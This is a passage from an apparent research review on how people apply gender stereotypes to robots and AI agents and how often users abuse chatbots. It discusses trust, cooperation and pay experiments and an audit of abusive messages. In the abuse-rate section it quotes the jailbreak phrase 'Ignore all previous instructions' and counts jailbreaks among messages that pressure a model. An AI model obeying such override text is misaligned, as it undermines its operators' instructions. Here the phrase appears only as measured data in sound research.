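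Other researchers have reported similar results. Neuteboom and de Graaf cite a 2020 study of robots in different occupations by Bryant and colleagues, which found that a robot's gender made no significant difference to people's trust in its competence. Parlangeli and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Rea, Wang and Young in which people interacted with a robot in person and applied few or no gender stereotypes to it. Dufour had noted by 2016 that the findings on robots conflicted.

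The largest study to report a null result is *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026). The researchers told 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people that they would see prototype faces for a virtual assistant. Participants rated nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral) for agency, communion, likeability and attractiveness, and said how willing they would be to interact with them. The gender of the face had no significant effect on any rating. Men and women did not favour faces of their own gender, and non-binary participants did not favour the neutral ones.

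Ratings did differ by the participants' own gender. Non-binary people rated all the faces lower than men and women did. For example, they gave 3.26 for agency on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.52 from men and 4.41 from women. Most of these gaps shrank or disappeared once Reina and colleagues accounted for the participants' attitudes to men and women. Those attitudes mostly did not change how people rated masculine faces relative to feminine ones. In particular, hostile sexism had no significant effect on men's ratings of agency or communion for any type of face.

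### Why the results disagree

Reina and colleagues suggest that the faces in their study were too subtle. Each picture stopped at the forehead, so it didn't show hair, the main feature Eyssel and Hegel had varied. Weak cues may also have affected the study by Neuteboom and de Graaf. In a small pretest, people placed Alexander at 5.56 on a nine-point scale from male to female, slightly on the female side of the middle. In *Models of (Often) Ambivalent Robot Stereotypes*, 120 people rated 80 robots online, and female robots seemed more communal when they had features such as eyelashes or clothing.

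Weak gender cues can't fully explain why some studies find stereotyping and others don't. The robots used by Grassini and colleagues scored 6.7 and 1.4 for masculinity on a seven-point scale in a pretest, so hardly anyone could have mistaken their gender. Participants still trusted the two robots equally and liked the feminine one only very slightly more. Nass and colleagues, by contrast, found stereotyping when a voice was the only cue. Missing perception checks don't explain the null results with tie and scarf or with cropped faces either, because other people had rated both sets of pictures for gender beforehand.

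Small samples make both kinds of result less reliable, because they can hide a modest effect or produce a striking one that later researchers fail to repeat. But sample size alone doesn't explain the different results, since the experiments with 240 and 314 people found stereotyping about jobs while the one with 359 found none about traits.

The number of faces or voices can matter as much as the number of participants. Reina and colleagues rightly used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual faces. But with only three faces of each gender, the result could be significant only if the difference between masculine and feminine faces was large compared with the differences among faces of the same gender. Recruiting more participants would have helped little. An experiment with only one picture of each gender, by contrast, can easily produce a significant difference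 that has nothing to do with gender.

What researchers asked people to judge explains more of the disagreement than any of this. The table sorts the main experiments by the question.

| Question | Gender mattered | Gender did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks would suit this agent? | Eyssel and Hegel; Parlangeli and colleagues; Grassini and colleagues, for masculine tasks | Grassini and colleagues, for feminine tasks |
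| How good or trustworthy is it at the task it is doing? | Nass and colleagues; Videira and DeAndrea, for feminine agents | Jones and Zellou; Neuteboom and de Graaf |
| What is it like, or do you like and trust it, with no particular task in view? | Eyssel and Hegel | Reina and colleagues; Grassini and colleagues |

Gender matters most consistently when people say which tasks would suit an agent they have only seen in a picture. They know almost nothing about what it can do, so its apparent gender is one of the few things they can base an answer on. People who have just been taught a lesson by an agent can judge its teaching instead. In Perugia and Lisy's tally of robot experiments, most effects of gender were on stereotyped judgements, which fits this pattern.

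Asking about tasks may also encourage the answers researchers are looking for. In the study by Parlangeli and colleagues, Italian participants rated robots for a set of jobs just after saying whether each job belonged to men or women. Many would have guessed the study's purpose, and even those who didn't were already thinking about gender. The ratings show that people can apply a stereotype to a robot when a question prompts them to, but they are weaker evidence that people do so unprompted.

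The task can also matter regardless of the agent's gender, as it did for Alexander and Alexandra. Parlangeli and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which people learned either to sort tools into a toolbox or to use a sewing machine, with help from a male or female robot. Those who sorted tools were more willing to deal with the robot again, whatever its gender. Some of the apparent preference for male agents may therefore be a preference for machines that do mechanical or analytical work.

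A robot that doesn't match gender stereotypes might seem a little more mechanical without people liking or trusting it less. Grassini and colleagues found that a robot seemed slightly more human when its described personality matched the stereotype for its apparent gender. Neuteboom and de Graaf saw a similar tendency when the robot's job matched its gender, but the result just missed statistical significance.

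Culture may influence whether people stereotype agents, but the results show no obvious pattern by country. Researchers found stereotyping in Germany, Italy, Singapore and the American experiments of the 1990s, while Jones and Zellou found none in California. These studies used different agents and questions, so they can't isolate the effect of culture. Familiarity with the job may matter too. Reina and colleagues cite research in which people with stronger gender stereotypes more often associated female-looking robots with care and customer service, while nurses and counsellors relied less on the robot's gender.

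People's gender stereotypes may also have weakened since 1997. Parlangeli and colleagues summarise an analysis of nearly 1.4 million tests of gender stereotypes taken between 2007 and 2018. Associations such as men with science and women with the arts, or men with careers and women with family, weakened by 13 to 19 per cent. A decline of that size could make an effect harder to detect in a small study, but would not remove it.

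American opinion polls since the 1940s show a more uneven change. People increasingly say that men and women are equally competent, but they still credit men with more agency, and women's lead in communion has grown. If people apply today's stereotypes to machines, they should rate male and female agents as about equally competent but female ones as warmer. Jones and Zellou's results fit the prediction about competence. In the 2026 avatar study, participants saw feminine faces as no more communal than masculine ones, which does not fit the prediction about warmth, but the faces were so subtly gendered that the study was a weak test of it.

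A finding that people rate male and female agents as equally competent does not by itself show that they don't carry stereotypes over from people to machines. It could mean that they no longer apply gender stereotypes to machines, or that they no longer hold that stereotype about people. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the same participants to judge men, women and agents on the same traits and tasks. Parlangeli and colleagues did part of this by first asking participants about human jobs. The participants' stereotypes about people were fairly mild. On a scale from 1 (only men should do the job) to 5 (only women should), the "female" jobs averaged 3.15 and the "male" ones 2.6, so even perfect carry-over would produce only a modest effect.

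## Do people treat male and female agents differently when something is at stake?

Most experiments on gender stereotypes ask people for their opinion of an agent, with nothing at stake. People might rate male and female agents as equally competent but still be less generous to one of them, or repeat a stereotype in a questionnaire but ignore it when they have something to lose. Several researchers have therefore added money to their experiments. In some, participants decide how much an agent gets, and in others the agent appears to decide whether a participant gets a bonus.

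### Playing for money against a labelled partner

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues (*iScience*, 2025) is the most informative of these because the same people faced both human and AI partners. In each round, the 402 participants, all recruited in the United Kingdom, chose whether to "go team" (cooperate) or "go solo" (betray the partner) without knowing what the partner would do. If both players cooperated, each scored 70 points, and if both betrayed, each scored 30. If only one betrayed, that player scored 100 and the other got nothing, so betraying scored more whatever the partner did. Participants earned cash for their points, an average of £3.91 each.

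Each participant played one round with each of eight partners, one for every combination of the two partner labels (human or AI) and the four gender labels. All the partners were simulated by a computer that chose their moves at random, so the "humans" and the "bots" differed only in their labels.

Participants also predicted each partner's move. This let Bazazi and colleagues classify a betrayal as exploitation if the participant had expected the partner to cooperate, and as distrust if not. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated with each kind of partner.

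| Partner's label | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2 | 55.0 |
| Male | 39.1 | 40.3 |
| Non-binary | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| No gender | 49.0 | 48.5 |

The partner's gender mattered much more than whether the partner was a human or an AI. People cooperated most with female partners and least with male ones, both human and AI. Overall, they cooperated with humans 50.7 per cent of the time and with AI 47.8 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Bazazi and colleagues found a significant difference between humans and AI only for female partners (p = 0.038), but this was one of four such comparisons and would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

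The results so far appear to favor female agents. A bot that always cooperated would have earned an average of 38.5 points per round if labeled female and 28.2 if labeled male.

### Did people exploit the female agents?

Trinity College Dublin's press release *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025) reported that people exploited female-labelled AI even more than they exploited women. The claim rests on how many betrayals were exploitation rather than distrust. Participants had expected their partner to cooperate in 48.6 per cent of betrayals of female partners, but in only 18.4 per cent of betrayals of male partners.

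Those percentages are shares of betrayals, however, and participants betrayed female partners less often than male ones. They betrayed female partners in 41.4 per cent of rounds, and 48.6 per cent of those betrayals were exploitative, so they exploited female partners in about 20 per cent of rounds. The same calculation gives 11 per cent for male partners. The gap is still large, but it is 9 points rather than 30.

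The table pools results for human and AI partners. The first column comes from the published paper, and the others are calculated from its figures. The counts in the supplement to the preprint by Bazazi and colleagues confirm the second column.

| Partner's label | Exploitation, % of betrayals | Exploitation, % of all choices | Partners expected to cooperate, % | Exploitation, % of partners expected to cooperate |
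|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 49 | 20 | 73 | 28 |
| Male | 18 | 11 | 40 | 28 |
| Non-binary | 45 | 22 | 66 | 34 |
| No gender | 37 | 19 | 61 | 31 |

Bazazi and colleagues note that male partners were the exception among the four groups. Participants exploited non-binary partners slightly more often than female partners, and partners without a gender almost as often as female partners.

Second, participants betrayed 28 per cent of the partners they expected to cooperate, whether female or male (last column). They exploited more female partners overall because they expected cooperation from more of them, and they seem to have been no more willing to take advantage of a trusting woman than of a trusting man.

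For example, a player who cares only about points betrays everybody, since betrayal always earns more points than cooperation. If that player also expects women to cooperate and men not to, the method counts the same behaviour as exploitation of the women and distrust of the men.

The expectation that women will cooperate more is a gender stereotype, though. *Large losses from little lies*, a study of people who misrepresent their gender in such games, reports that experiments between people conflict on whether women cooperate more, but that participants expect women to be more altruistic in almost all studies that make gender visible. In the British experiment, women did cooperate somewhat more than men, about 52 per cent of the time compared with 45 per cent. Participants predicted cooperation from 73 per cent of female partners and 40 per cent of male ones, a gap nearly five times as large.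 Part of the difference may come from asking for a yes-or-no prediction, because someone who knew the true rates and always guessed the more likely move would predict cooperation from every woman and betrayal from every man.

### Was it worse for female AI than for women?

The supplement to the preprint also divides the betrayals by whether the partner was human or AI. Participants exploited female humans in about 16 per cent of rounds and female bots in about 24 per cent. For male partners, the figures were about 7 and 15 per cent. Participants therefore exploited bots about 8 percentage points more often than humans of the same gender, whether male or female. Being a bot and being female each seem to have increased a partner's risk of exploitation, with no further increase for the combination.

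Female partners were about 9 percentage points more likely to be exploited than male ones, among both humans and AI. The relative difference was smaller with AI, where female partners were exploited about 1.6 times as often as male ones, compared with more than twice as often among humans. The gender gap in cooperation also looks smaller with AI (15 points rather than 23), but an overall test found no significant difference between the human and AI patterns.

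Bazazi and colleagues also write in the published paper's abstract that participants distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, but their results suggest the opposite. Participants betrayed male-labelled humans out of apparent distrust in about 54 per cent of rounds, and male-labelled bots in about 45 per cent. The press release describes the distrust as comparable, which is closer to the data.

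Women cooperated about equally with humans and AI. Men cooperated with humans 47.9 per cent of the time and with AI 42.7 per cent, mainly because they were more willing to exploit AI partners. But women distinguished more between male and female partners. They cooperated with 69 per cent of female humans and 38 per cent of male ones, while men cooperated with 54 and 40 per cent. With AI partners, the gap between female and male narrowed to 17 points for women and was 12 points for men.

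Two features of the method are reasons for caution about all these figures. Bazazi and colleagues told participants that the bots had learned by watching humans play, and that the bots then had to identify with a gender "based on their experience with the game". A participant could reasonably take this to mean that a "female" bot had learned to play as women do. The label would then be information about the bot's strategy, which a woman's voice on a phone is not. Participants also entered their move and their prediction on the same screen. Someone who had decided to betray their partner could predict that the partner would betray them, to feel better about it. If people do this more readily when the partner is male, the method undercounts the exploitation of men.

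Some participants may also have doubted that the "humans" were people, because they met a string of strangers in quick succession. Bazazi and colleagues added random waits of one to five seconds to make the partners more believable. Participants who still had doubts were in effect playing bots in every round, which would hide some of the difference in how people treated humans and AI.

Nationality may matter as well. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared players of the same game in the United States and Japan, without looking at the partner's gender. In the United States, 49 per cent cooperated with humans and 36 per cent with AI. In Japan, the rates were 41 and 42 per cent. Players in both countries expected about as much cooperation from AI as from humans, so distrust alone doesn't explain why Americans cooperated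 less with AI. The British result falls between the two. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that gender labels made their bots seem more human and so raised cooperation, but they would need to compare labelled and unlabelled bots to show it.

### Paying Johan and Johanna

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people may cooperate because they expect their partner to cooperate too, rather than out of kindness. Asking them to divide money avoids this problem, because the partner cannot betray them.

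Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick and colleagues at the University of Zurich and SKEMA Business School studied how 189 office and other knowledge workers split money with AI assistants (Boran, 2026, *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay*). The workers put on virtual-reality headsets and brainstormed workplace problems with a series of assistants. "Johan" wore jeans and a T-shirt and had a male voice, while "Johanna" wore a skirt and had a female one. Both ran on the same OpenAI language model. After each task, the workers divided up to four Swiss francs between themselves and the assistant. They gave Johan an average of CHF 2.96 and Johanna CHF 2.54, and both men and women gave Johanna less.

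Johanna received about 14 per cent less than Johan, but news reports gave a smaller gap. Hill (2026), in *Female AI Agents Got Paid Less According To New Study*, wrote that female agents received 10.25 per cent less than male ones, and Euronews rounded this to 10 per cent in its headline, *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026). A cut of 10.25 per cent from Johan's pay would have left Johanna with CHF 2.66, which is more than she received. The figure fits much better as a share of the four francs available, since 10.25 per cent of that is 41 centimes and the averages differ by 42.

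Hausfeld and colleagues then interviewed 34 of the participants. Thirty denied that they would trust or reward an assistant differently because of its gender, and one pointed out that a machine doesn't have a gender. The researchers call this a "metacognitive blind spot", meaning people know they should be fair but don't notice when they aren't. The volunteers in the 1990s experiments on computer voices made similar denials.

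The average gap doesn't prove that most people were unfair, but it is unlikely to come from only a few very unfair ones. If only four people in every 34 had favoured Johan, each would have had to give Johanna about CHF 3.57 less than him, nearly everything on offer. Unless the people interviewed were unusual, some of those who said they treated the two alike must have favoured Johan.

The participants could still have been telling the truth about gender. They rated Johanna as less human-like than Johan, although the two had scored about the same in a pilot study. Hausfeld and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether people paid Johanna less because she seemed female or because she seemed less human. Boran describes only one participant who noticed a contradiction mid-interview. That participant had just insisted that appearance shouldn't affect rewards, then realised that they had paid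 the more human-like assistant more. They had overlooked the effect of human-likeness, which need not have anything to do with gender.

The researchers suggest that the two explanations may be one, since some earlier work found that people see women as less than fully human. If a female appearance made Johanna seem less human, then her gender did lower her pay, though indirectly. But the research on agents doesn't clearly support a link between looking female and seeming less human. Bazazi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people generally see female bots as *more* human-like than male ones. It seems at least as likely to me that something about this particular avatar or voice was slightly off. With only one avatar of each gender, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Testing several Johans and several Johannas, matched again for human-likeness during the task itself,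 would help a good deal.

The money is also hard to interpret. The researchers presented it as funding for the AI's development rather than as a wage, so a participant who thought an assistant needed improvement had a reason to give that assistant more. The experiment also took place in a 30-minute laboratory session in one country.

Boran compares the result with Ireland's gender pay gap, which was 9.6 per cent in 2022. Part-time work, career breaks and differences in occupation all affect that national figure, so it can't serve as a human comparison group. To show that a habit of underpaying women had carried over to machines, the researchers would have needed some participants to divide the same money with a human Johan or Johanna after the same task.

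### When the agent hands out the money

Agents can also decide who gets paid. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) reports an experiment in which 556 American adults worked online in teams of three. They tried to identify the robber among five cartoon suspects, first alone and then together, in a puzzle with no obviously correct answer. Participants were told that a manager would then choose the best player, who would receive an extra £0.50. The manager was described as either human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. In fact there was no manager, and the winner was chosen at random.

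Participants rated managers from 0 to 10 on trustworthiness, competence, fairness and whether they would work with a similar manager again, both before the game and after the decision. The manager's gender made little difference to ratings before the game. After the decision, winners raised their ratings and losers lowered them. Winners were more positive about male managers than female ones, while losers lowered their ratings most for female AI managers. Cui and Yasseri conclude that bias against female leaders extends to machines.

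This experiment has a human comparison group. Among the winners, female human managers fared worst, not female AI managers. Among the losers, the differences between types of manager were statistically significant only for men. The groups were also small, with only about 15 winners and 30 losers per group, because there were six kinds of manager, each team of three had one winner, and results were reported separately for men and women.

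The main statistical model doesn't quite test the conclusion either, because it compares each group with people who had won an award from a male human manager. Losers rated female AI managers significantly lower than those winners rated theirs, but they did the same to AI managers of unspecified gender. Some of the difference comes from the disappointment of losing. Showing that people punish a female AI for bad news would require comparing losers who had a female AI manager directly with losers who had a male one. A significant drop for one and a non-significant drop for the other doesn't show that the two drops differ.

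A larger follow-up from the same research group, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026), did not find the penalty. The researchers ran two preregistered experiments with 2,505 people, using the same game but only AI managers. In the first, 1,157 participants read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager". It described the manager either as a confident problem-solver or as struggling with complex problems and giving in to opposition.

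The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings; winning or losing the award mattered most. About 780 of these participants missed the award, far more than in the earlier study, and they judged female managers no more harshly than male ones. They were more forgiving of managers described as capable, regardless of gender.

The second experiment replaced the descriptions with faces. 152 people repeatedly chose which of two blurry variations on a face looked more like, say, a highly competent woman, and a computer averaged their choices to make the faces. This time gender seemed to matter, but in the opposite direction from the 2025 result. Participants found feminine-looking managers more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones. The differences were tiny, accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, and they appeared mainly among people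 who had won.

Han and colleagues argue that a face makes people fall back on habits they use for judging other people, while text keeps their attention on competence. That may be right, but the way they measured gender allows another explanation. Many participants saw the "male" face as feminine or the "female" one as masculine, so the analysis uses the gender that each participant perceived. Participants reported this at the end, after they knew whether they had won. Someone who had just received a bonus and felt warmly towards the manager may have found an ambiguous face more feminine. Liking the manager would then have affected its perceived gender, rather than the reverse. This would also explain why the effect appeared mostly among winners. An analysis by assigned gender would avoid this problem, but it would probably find a weaker effect because so many participants misread the faces.

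The 2025 finding might still hold for some people. Cui and Yasseri analysed men and women separately and found the clearest differences among men. The follow-up pooled men and women, which could have diluted those differences. For now, though, the larger experiments give little reason to think that people resent bad news more when it comes from a female AI. All the managers were AI, so the experiments also can't show whether people would have judged human managers the same way.

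The participants had money at stake, but they couldn't do anything to the manager except give it a low rating.

Cui and Yasseri cite research by Mahmood and Huang on voice assistants that make mistakes, in which male users preferred apologetic assistants with feminine voices to apologetic ones with masculine voices. This fits a stereotype of women as accommodating. The research compared artificial voices, so it can't show whether men also prefer a woman's apology to a man's. If the preference is real, companies have a commercial reason to give unreliable products a feminine voice and have them apologise.

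## How often do people abuse conversational agents?

In experiments with money at stake, participants could do little worse to an agent than betray or underpay it. Ordinary users can say what they like, and several researchers have searched conversation logs for abuse. Published rates range from under 1 per cent to 50 per cent, mostly because researchers differed in what they counted as abuse, which systems they studied and whether they counted messages or whole conversations. The 50 per cent figure, which is still cited, includes some behaviour that few people would call abusive.

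*Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (De Angeli, 2009) includes part of a real conversation that shows why the unit of measurement matters. An anonymous user swore twice at Jabberwacky, an online chatbot designed for entertainment, and the chatbot objected to the rudeness. When the user made an obscene remark about its mother, it asked whether the user liked cake. The user went on to have a long pornographic conversation with it.

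Suppose one user sent 50 messages in a single conversation, 40 of them obscene, while nine other people each had one conversation of ten polite messages. Then 10 per cent of conversations would contain abuse, but 29 per cent of messages would be abusive. If each of the ten people had sent ten messages and sworn in one of them, every conversation would contain abuse, but only 10 per cent of messages would be abusive.

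Even specialists confuse the share of conversations that contain abuse with the share of utterances that are abusive. New Statesman (2021) reported abuse in around 30 per cent of conversations with Kuki, a chatbot presented as a young woman in the style of Japanese animation. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) gives the range in earlier research as 5 to 30 per cent of users' utterances. The 30 per cent is probably the same figure in both, but as a share of utterances it would mean much more abuse.

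### The early counts

In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) analysed spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky and found that about 11 per cent of their sample dealt with hard-core sex. They also found that 10 per cent of the word stems in the logs were abusive (a stem is the root that "insult" and "insulting" share). Tysome (2006), reporting De Angeli's early results in *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence*, gave 11 per cent as the share of conversations that were pornographic.

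*Let's Change the Subject* (2019), a study of how virtual assistants respond to sexual harassment, cites the 11 per cent as an earlier finding on levels of abuse. Some of the pornographic conversations were surely harassment, like the one De Angeli printed, but a user who wants sexual chat from an entertainment bot isn't necessarily hostile to it.

De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that the claim that people treat computers like people may need qualifying, partly because its supporters had too often left out users' nastier replies. In their view, people treat a talking computer as something "not quite an object yet not quite human". The logs show that users were abusive as well as polite, but not whether Jabberwacky got more abuse than a human stranger would have, because nobody collected anonymous chats with human strangers on the same site.

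*Let's Change the Subject* ran a keyword search on 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States and found abuse in about 5 per cent of them, most of it sexually explicit. *New Statesman* gives the same figure for "interactions with Alexa", in an article about Cercas Curry's work on the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots for Alexa users. If the figure comes from those chatbots, it reflects small talk with experimental bots and is a poor guide to how people speak to Alexa when they want a timer or the weather.

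A keyword search also wrongly counts users who swear for emphasis and misses those who are abusive in polite words. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore recruited eight gender studies students to rate 6,837 messages. At least three students rated each message after seeing what came just before it. The scale ran from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (strongly abusive), and 20.4 per cent of the ratings were on the abusive side.

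The 20.4 per cent figure doesn't show how often abuse normally occurs, because the researchers wanted plenty of abuse for testing detection software. For two of their three chatbots, they grouped conversations by how many sentences contained words from lists of profanities and hate speech, then drew messages from every group. This gave conversations full of such words far more weight than a random sample would have.

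They labelled everything only for the third system, CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers on Facebook Messenger. For CarbonBot, 6.7 per cent of the ratings classed messages as abusive. That figure includes even the mildest category, for messages that were impolite but "still conversational". CarbonBot told its users that it recorded the conversations, which may have restrained some of them.

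The students agreed fairly well on whether a message was abusive (0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on how severe it was (0.46), and they disagreed on whether "wtf" was abuse. If trained readers can't always agree on what counts as abuse, some of the variation between studies is unavoidable.

In the whole ConvAbuse collection, 92 per cent of the abuse targeted the chatbot. About 40 per cent of it was sexual harassment, 19 per cent was sexist and 12 per cent attacked the bot's intelligence. By contrast, Cercas Curry and colleagues found that only 47 per cent of the offensive posts in one Twitter collection addressed the person the writer was talking to.

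CarbonBot's 6.7 per cent is close to the 6.6 per cent of comments labelled abusive in a large collection from Wikipedia, but the match is probably a coincidence. It is not good evidence that people are about as rude to bots as to other editors. Cercas Curry and colleagues avoid comparing overall rates because the collections were sampled differently and their labels cover different things.

The table sets the main counts beside two from the 2026 audit by Zeng and colleagues, which is by far the largest.

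| Source | Agent | What the figure counts | Rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Angeli and Brahnam | Jabberwacky | Hard-core sexual talk, as a share of the sample | 11 |
| *Let’s Change the Subject* | Assistant used by US customers | Abuse found by keyword, as a share of the collection | 5 |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | Three chatbots, two sampled by keyword | Ratings of messages as at least mildly abusive | 20.4 |
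| Cercas Curry and colleagues | CarbonBot, every message | Ratings of messages as at least mildly abusive | 6.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 language models | Messages flagged by either of two detectors | 5.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 language models | Messages that mistreat the assistant, after correction | 0.9 |

### How 5 per cent became 0.9 per cent

Zeng and colleagues analysed 777,453 English conversations containing 1,498,473 user messages. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models, and on a demonstration page for a model called Vicuna.

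The researchers used two detectors. One was a list of word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats, profanity, jailbreaks and sexual demands, meant to catch pressure or hostility aimed at the assistant. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which labels text as harassing, hateful, sexual or violent regardless of its target. At least one detector flagged 4.96 per cent of messages and 6.82 per cent of conversations. The rates are close because the average user sent only about two messages.

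Zeng and colleagues estimated how much of this was mistreatment of the assistant by keeping moderation flags for harassment and hate and excluding those for sex and violence alone. The word patterns flagged 31,755 messages and the classifier 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were in both sets. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The word patterns miss polite requests for toxic text, while the classifier misses jailbreaks such as "Ignore all previous instructions", which contain nothing toxic.

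A language model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, then read samples of the flagged messages and judged which were really mistreatment of the assistant. This gave an estimate of each detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Multiplying the number of messages in each group by the group's precision gives the corrected total.

| Flagged by | Messages | Precision, % | Estimated mistreatment |
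|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5 | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0 | 1,134 |
| Moderation classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1 | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Dividing 13,470 by 1,498,473 gives 0.90 per cent, or about one message in 111.

After correction, most of that 0.90 per cent consisted of jailbreaks (0.35 per cent of messages) and sexual demands (0.32 per cent), a category that includes requests for erotic stories. Profanity, insults and threats made up about 0.13 per cent of messages after the same correction, or about 0.2 per cent with every genuine case that only the moderation classifier caught. On this evidence, people on the site directed plain verbal abuse at a model in one or two messages per thousand.

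Swearing is a particularly poor guide to abuse. Only nine of the 78 sampled messages that the profanity patterns had flagged were abuse of the assistant. Jailbreaks were easier to identify, but the 6,403 jailbreak flags covered only 2,199 different texts, because people paste prompts they have found online.

Nearly all the abuse in ConvAbuse targeted the chatbot, whereas only 8.1 per cent of what the moderation classifier alone flagged in 2023 was aimed at the model. Both the methods and the systems differed. Users can ask a language model for a racist short story, and many did. ELIZA, the simple imitation psychotherapist that was one of the three ConvAbuse systems, could not write one, so a user who wanted offensive text could do little but insult it.

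### What the correction leaves out

The calculation removes false alarms but doesn't add the cases that both detectors missed. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment, or 13.8 per cent. If that rate held for all unflagged messages, the missed cases would outnumber the detected ones by more than ten to one.

I wouldn't take the 13.8 per cent literally, because the 29 messages all came from one part of the collection and the margin of error runs from 5.5 to 30.6 per cent. All four cases were role-play pressure or attempts to get forbidden content, not insults, but 29 messages are too few to show that missed insults are rare. The margin of error for the 0.90 per cent, from 0.82 to 0.99, doesn't account for missed cases, so I would read that figure as the share the detectors caught rather than the total.

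The precision figures are also somewhat uncertain. A human researcher rechecked 107 of the language model's judgements and agreed with most of them, but all 107 came from profanity, one of the eight word-pattern categories. The recheck left out jailbreaks and sexual demands, which make up most of the corrected total.

### Which models, and at what point in a conversation

The share of conversations containing harassment ranged from 0.54 per cent for claude-1, an early Anthropic model, to 7.21 per cent for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model, among the 24 models with enough data. To test whether the most harassed models had provoked their users, Zeng and colleagues compared users' first messages with later ones.

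The harassment rate in users' first messages ranged from 0.20 to 7.03 per cent across models, and the highest rate was still 15 times the lowest after the researchers removed duplicate openings. In messages that followed a reply, the rate ranged only from 0.34 to 2.26 per cent. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from who uses each model and what those users want to try.

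This part of the audit relies only on the moderation classifier, though. According to the table's precision figures, only about 13 per cent of the classifier's harassment and hate flags marked hostility toward the assistant. The thirteenfold range may arise mainly because people who want toxic text seek out models with weak safeguards.

Jailbreaks and other attempts at pressure were most common in the first message, at 1.14 per cent, and fell by half in the second. Profanity, insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the word patterns flagged 0.53 per cent of second messages and 1.25 per cent of twelfth ones. Because these figures follow the same conversations throughout, the increase can't be explained by polite users leaving earlier.

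Zeng and colleagues interpret the rise as growing frustration. That is plausible, but profanity dominates this group of flags and was rarely aimed at the assistant. Long role-plays with foul-mouthed characters could explain some of the rise even if users weren't frustrated.

### Apologies and what follows them

The word patterns flagged 3.16 per cent of the messages users sent right after the assistant apologised, compared with 1.66 per cent of those sent after its other replies. After adjustment for refusals, the length of the reply and other features of the conversation, the odds of a flag were still 1.56 times as high after an apology using the word patterns, and 2.19 times as high using the moderation classifier. The association appeared in 20 of the 23 models with enough data.

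Across models, however, those that apologised more received less harassment after their replies (a correlation of −0.47, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Both findings can be true, because an apology often comes after something has gone wrong, but models that apologise often may be better trained and go wrong less.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that apologetic models attract calmer users and frustrate them less. Their data provide little evidence that these models attract calmer users, because a model's apology rate had almost no correlation (0.05) with harassment in first messages.

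It is also unclear whether apologies themselves annoy people. More than half of the genuine apologies in a sample came with a refusal or no real answer, so users may have been reacting to the lack of help. The association remained when the researchers excluded replies marked as refusals, and when they excluded conversations with jailbreaks. But users may also have been reacting to the mistakes that prompted some of the apologies. When the researchers also accounted for whether the user's previous message was hostile, the increase in the odds shrank from 56 to 25 per cent on the word patterns. Testing whether the apology matters would require randomly adding it to or removing it from otherwise identical replies.

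### Where "up to 50 per cent" came from

In the 2026 UTS article, Vijeyarasa writes that a 2025 study found that up to half of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. Carroll, in *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*, traces the claim to an article in the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice*. That article appears to be *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures* (Gupta and Chhabria, 2026), which the journal put online in 2025. Its abstract describes an analysis of how AI in sex and care work affects women, and doesn't mention any count of conversations. The number probably came from an older source.

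The most likely origin is a 2015 interview with Sheryl Brahnam, De Angeli's co-author, which survives as Emerj's *Calling Siri Names?*. Brahnam said that about 10 to 50 per cent of interactions were abusive. She counted as abuse both language that would be unacceptable between people and any use of the agent for something other than its purpose, as when a student treats a teaching agent as something other than a teacher. That definition would include a pupil asking a history tutoring agent about football.

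Later sources soon dropped the second half of the definition and applied the range to people's interactions in general, though it described variation across the particular logs that Brahnam's team had studied. Darrow (2016), in *Here's Why You Should Stop Swearing at Siri Right Now*, credited the range to a 2015 post on the website TechEmergence, apparently the same interview, and described it as the share of interactions in which people abused, mocked or were mean to the agent. Siegel, in *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience*, described it as the share of "our interactions" with conversational agents that are abusive.

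The UTS article also gives a range of 10 to 44 per cent, from a 2020 study. That study seems to have been an experiment on how agents should respond to abuse, so it probably quoted the range as background. The lower end is similar to the early Jabberwacky results. The upper end may come from *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom* (Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering, 2008), which studied 59 adolescents talking to a female teaching agent during a social studies lesson. If so, the 44 per cent figure describes only a few classes of teenagers.

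### What is known about everyday assistants

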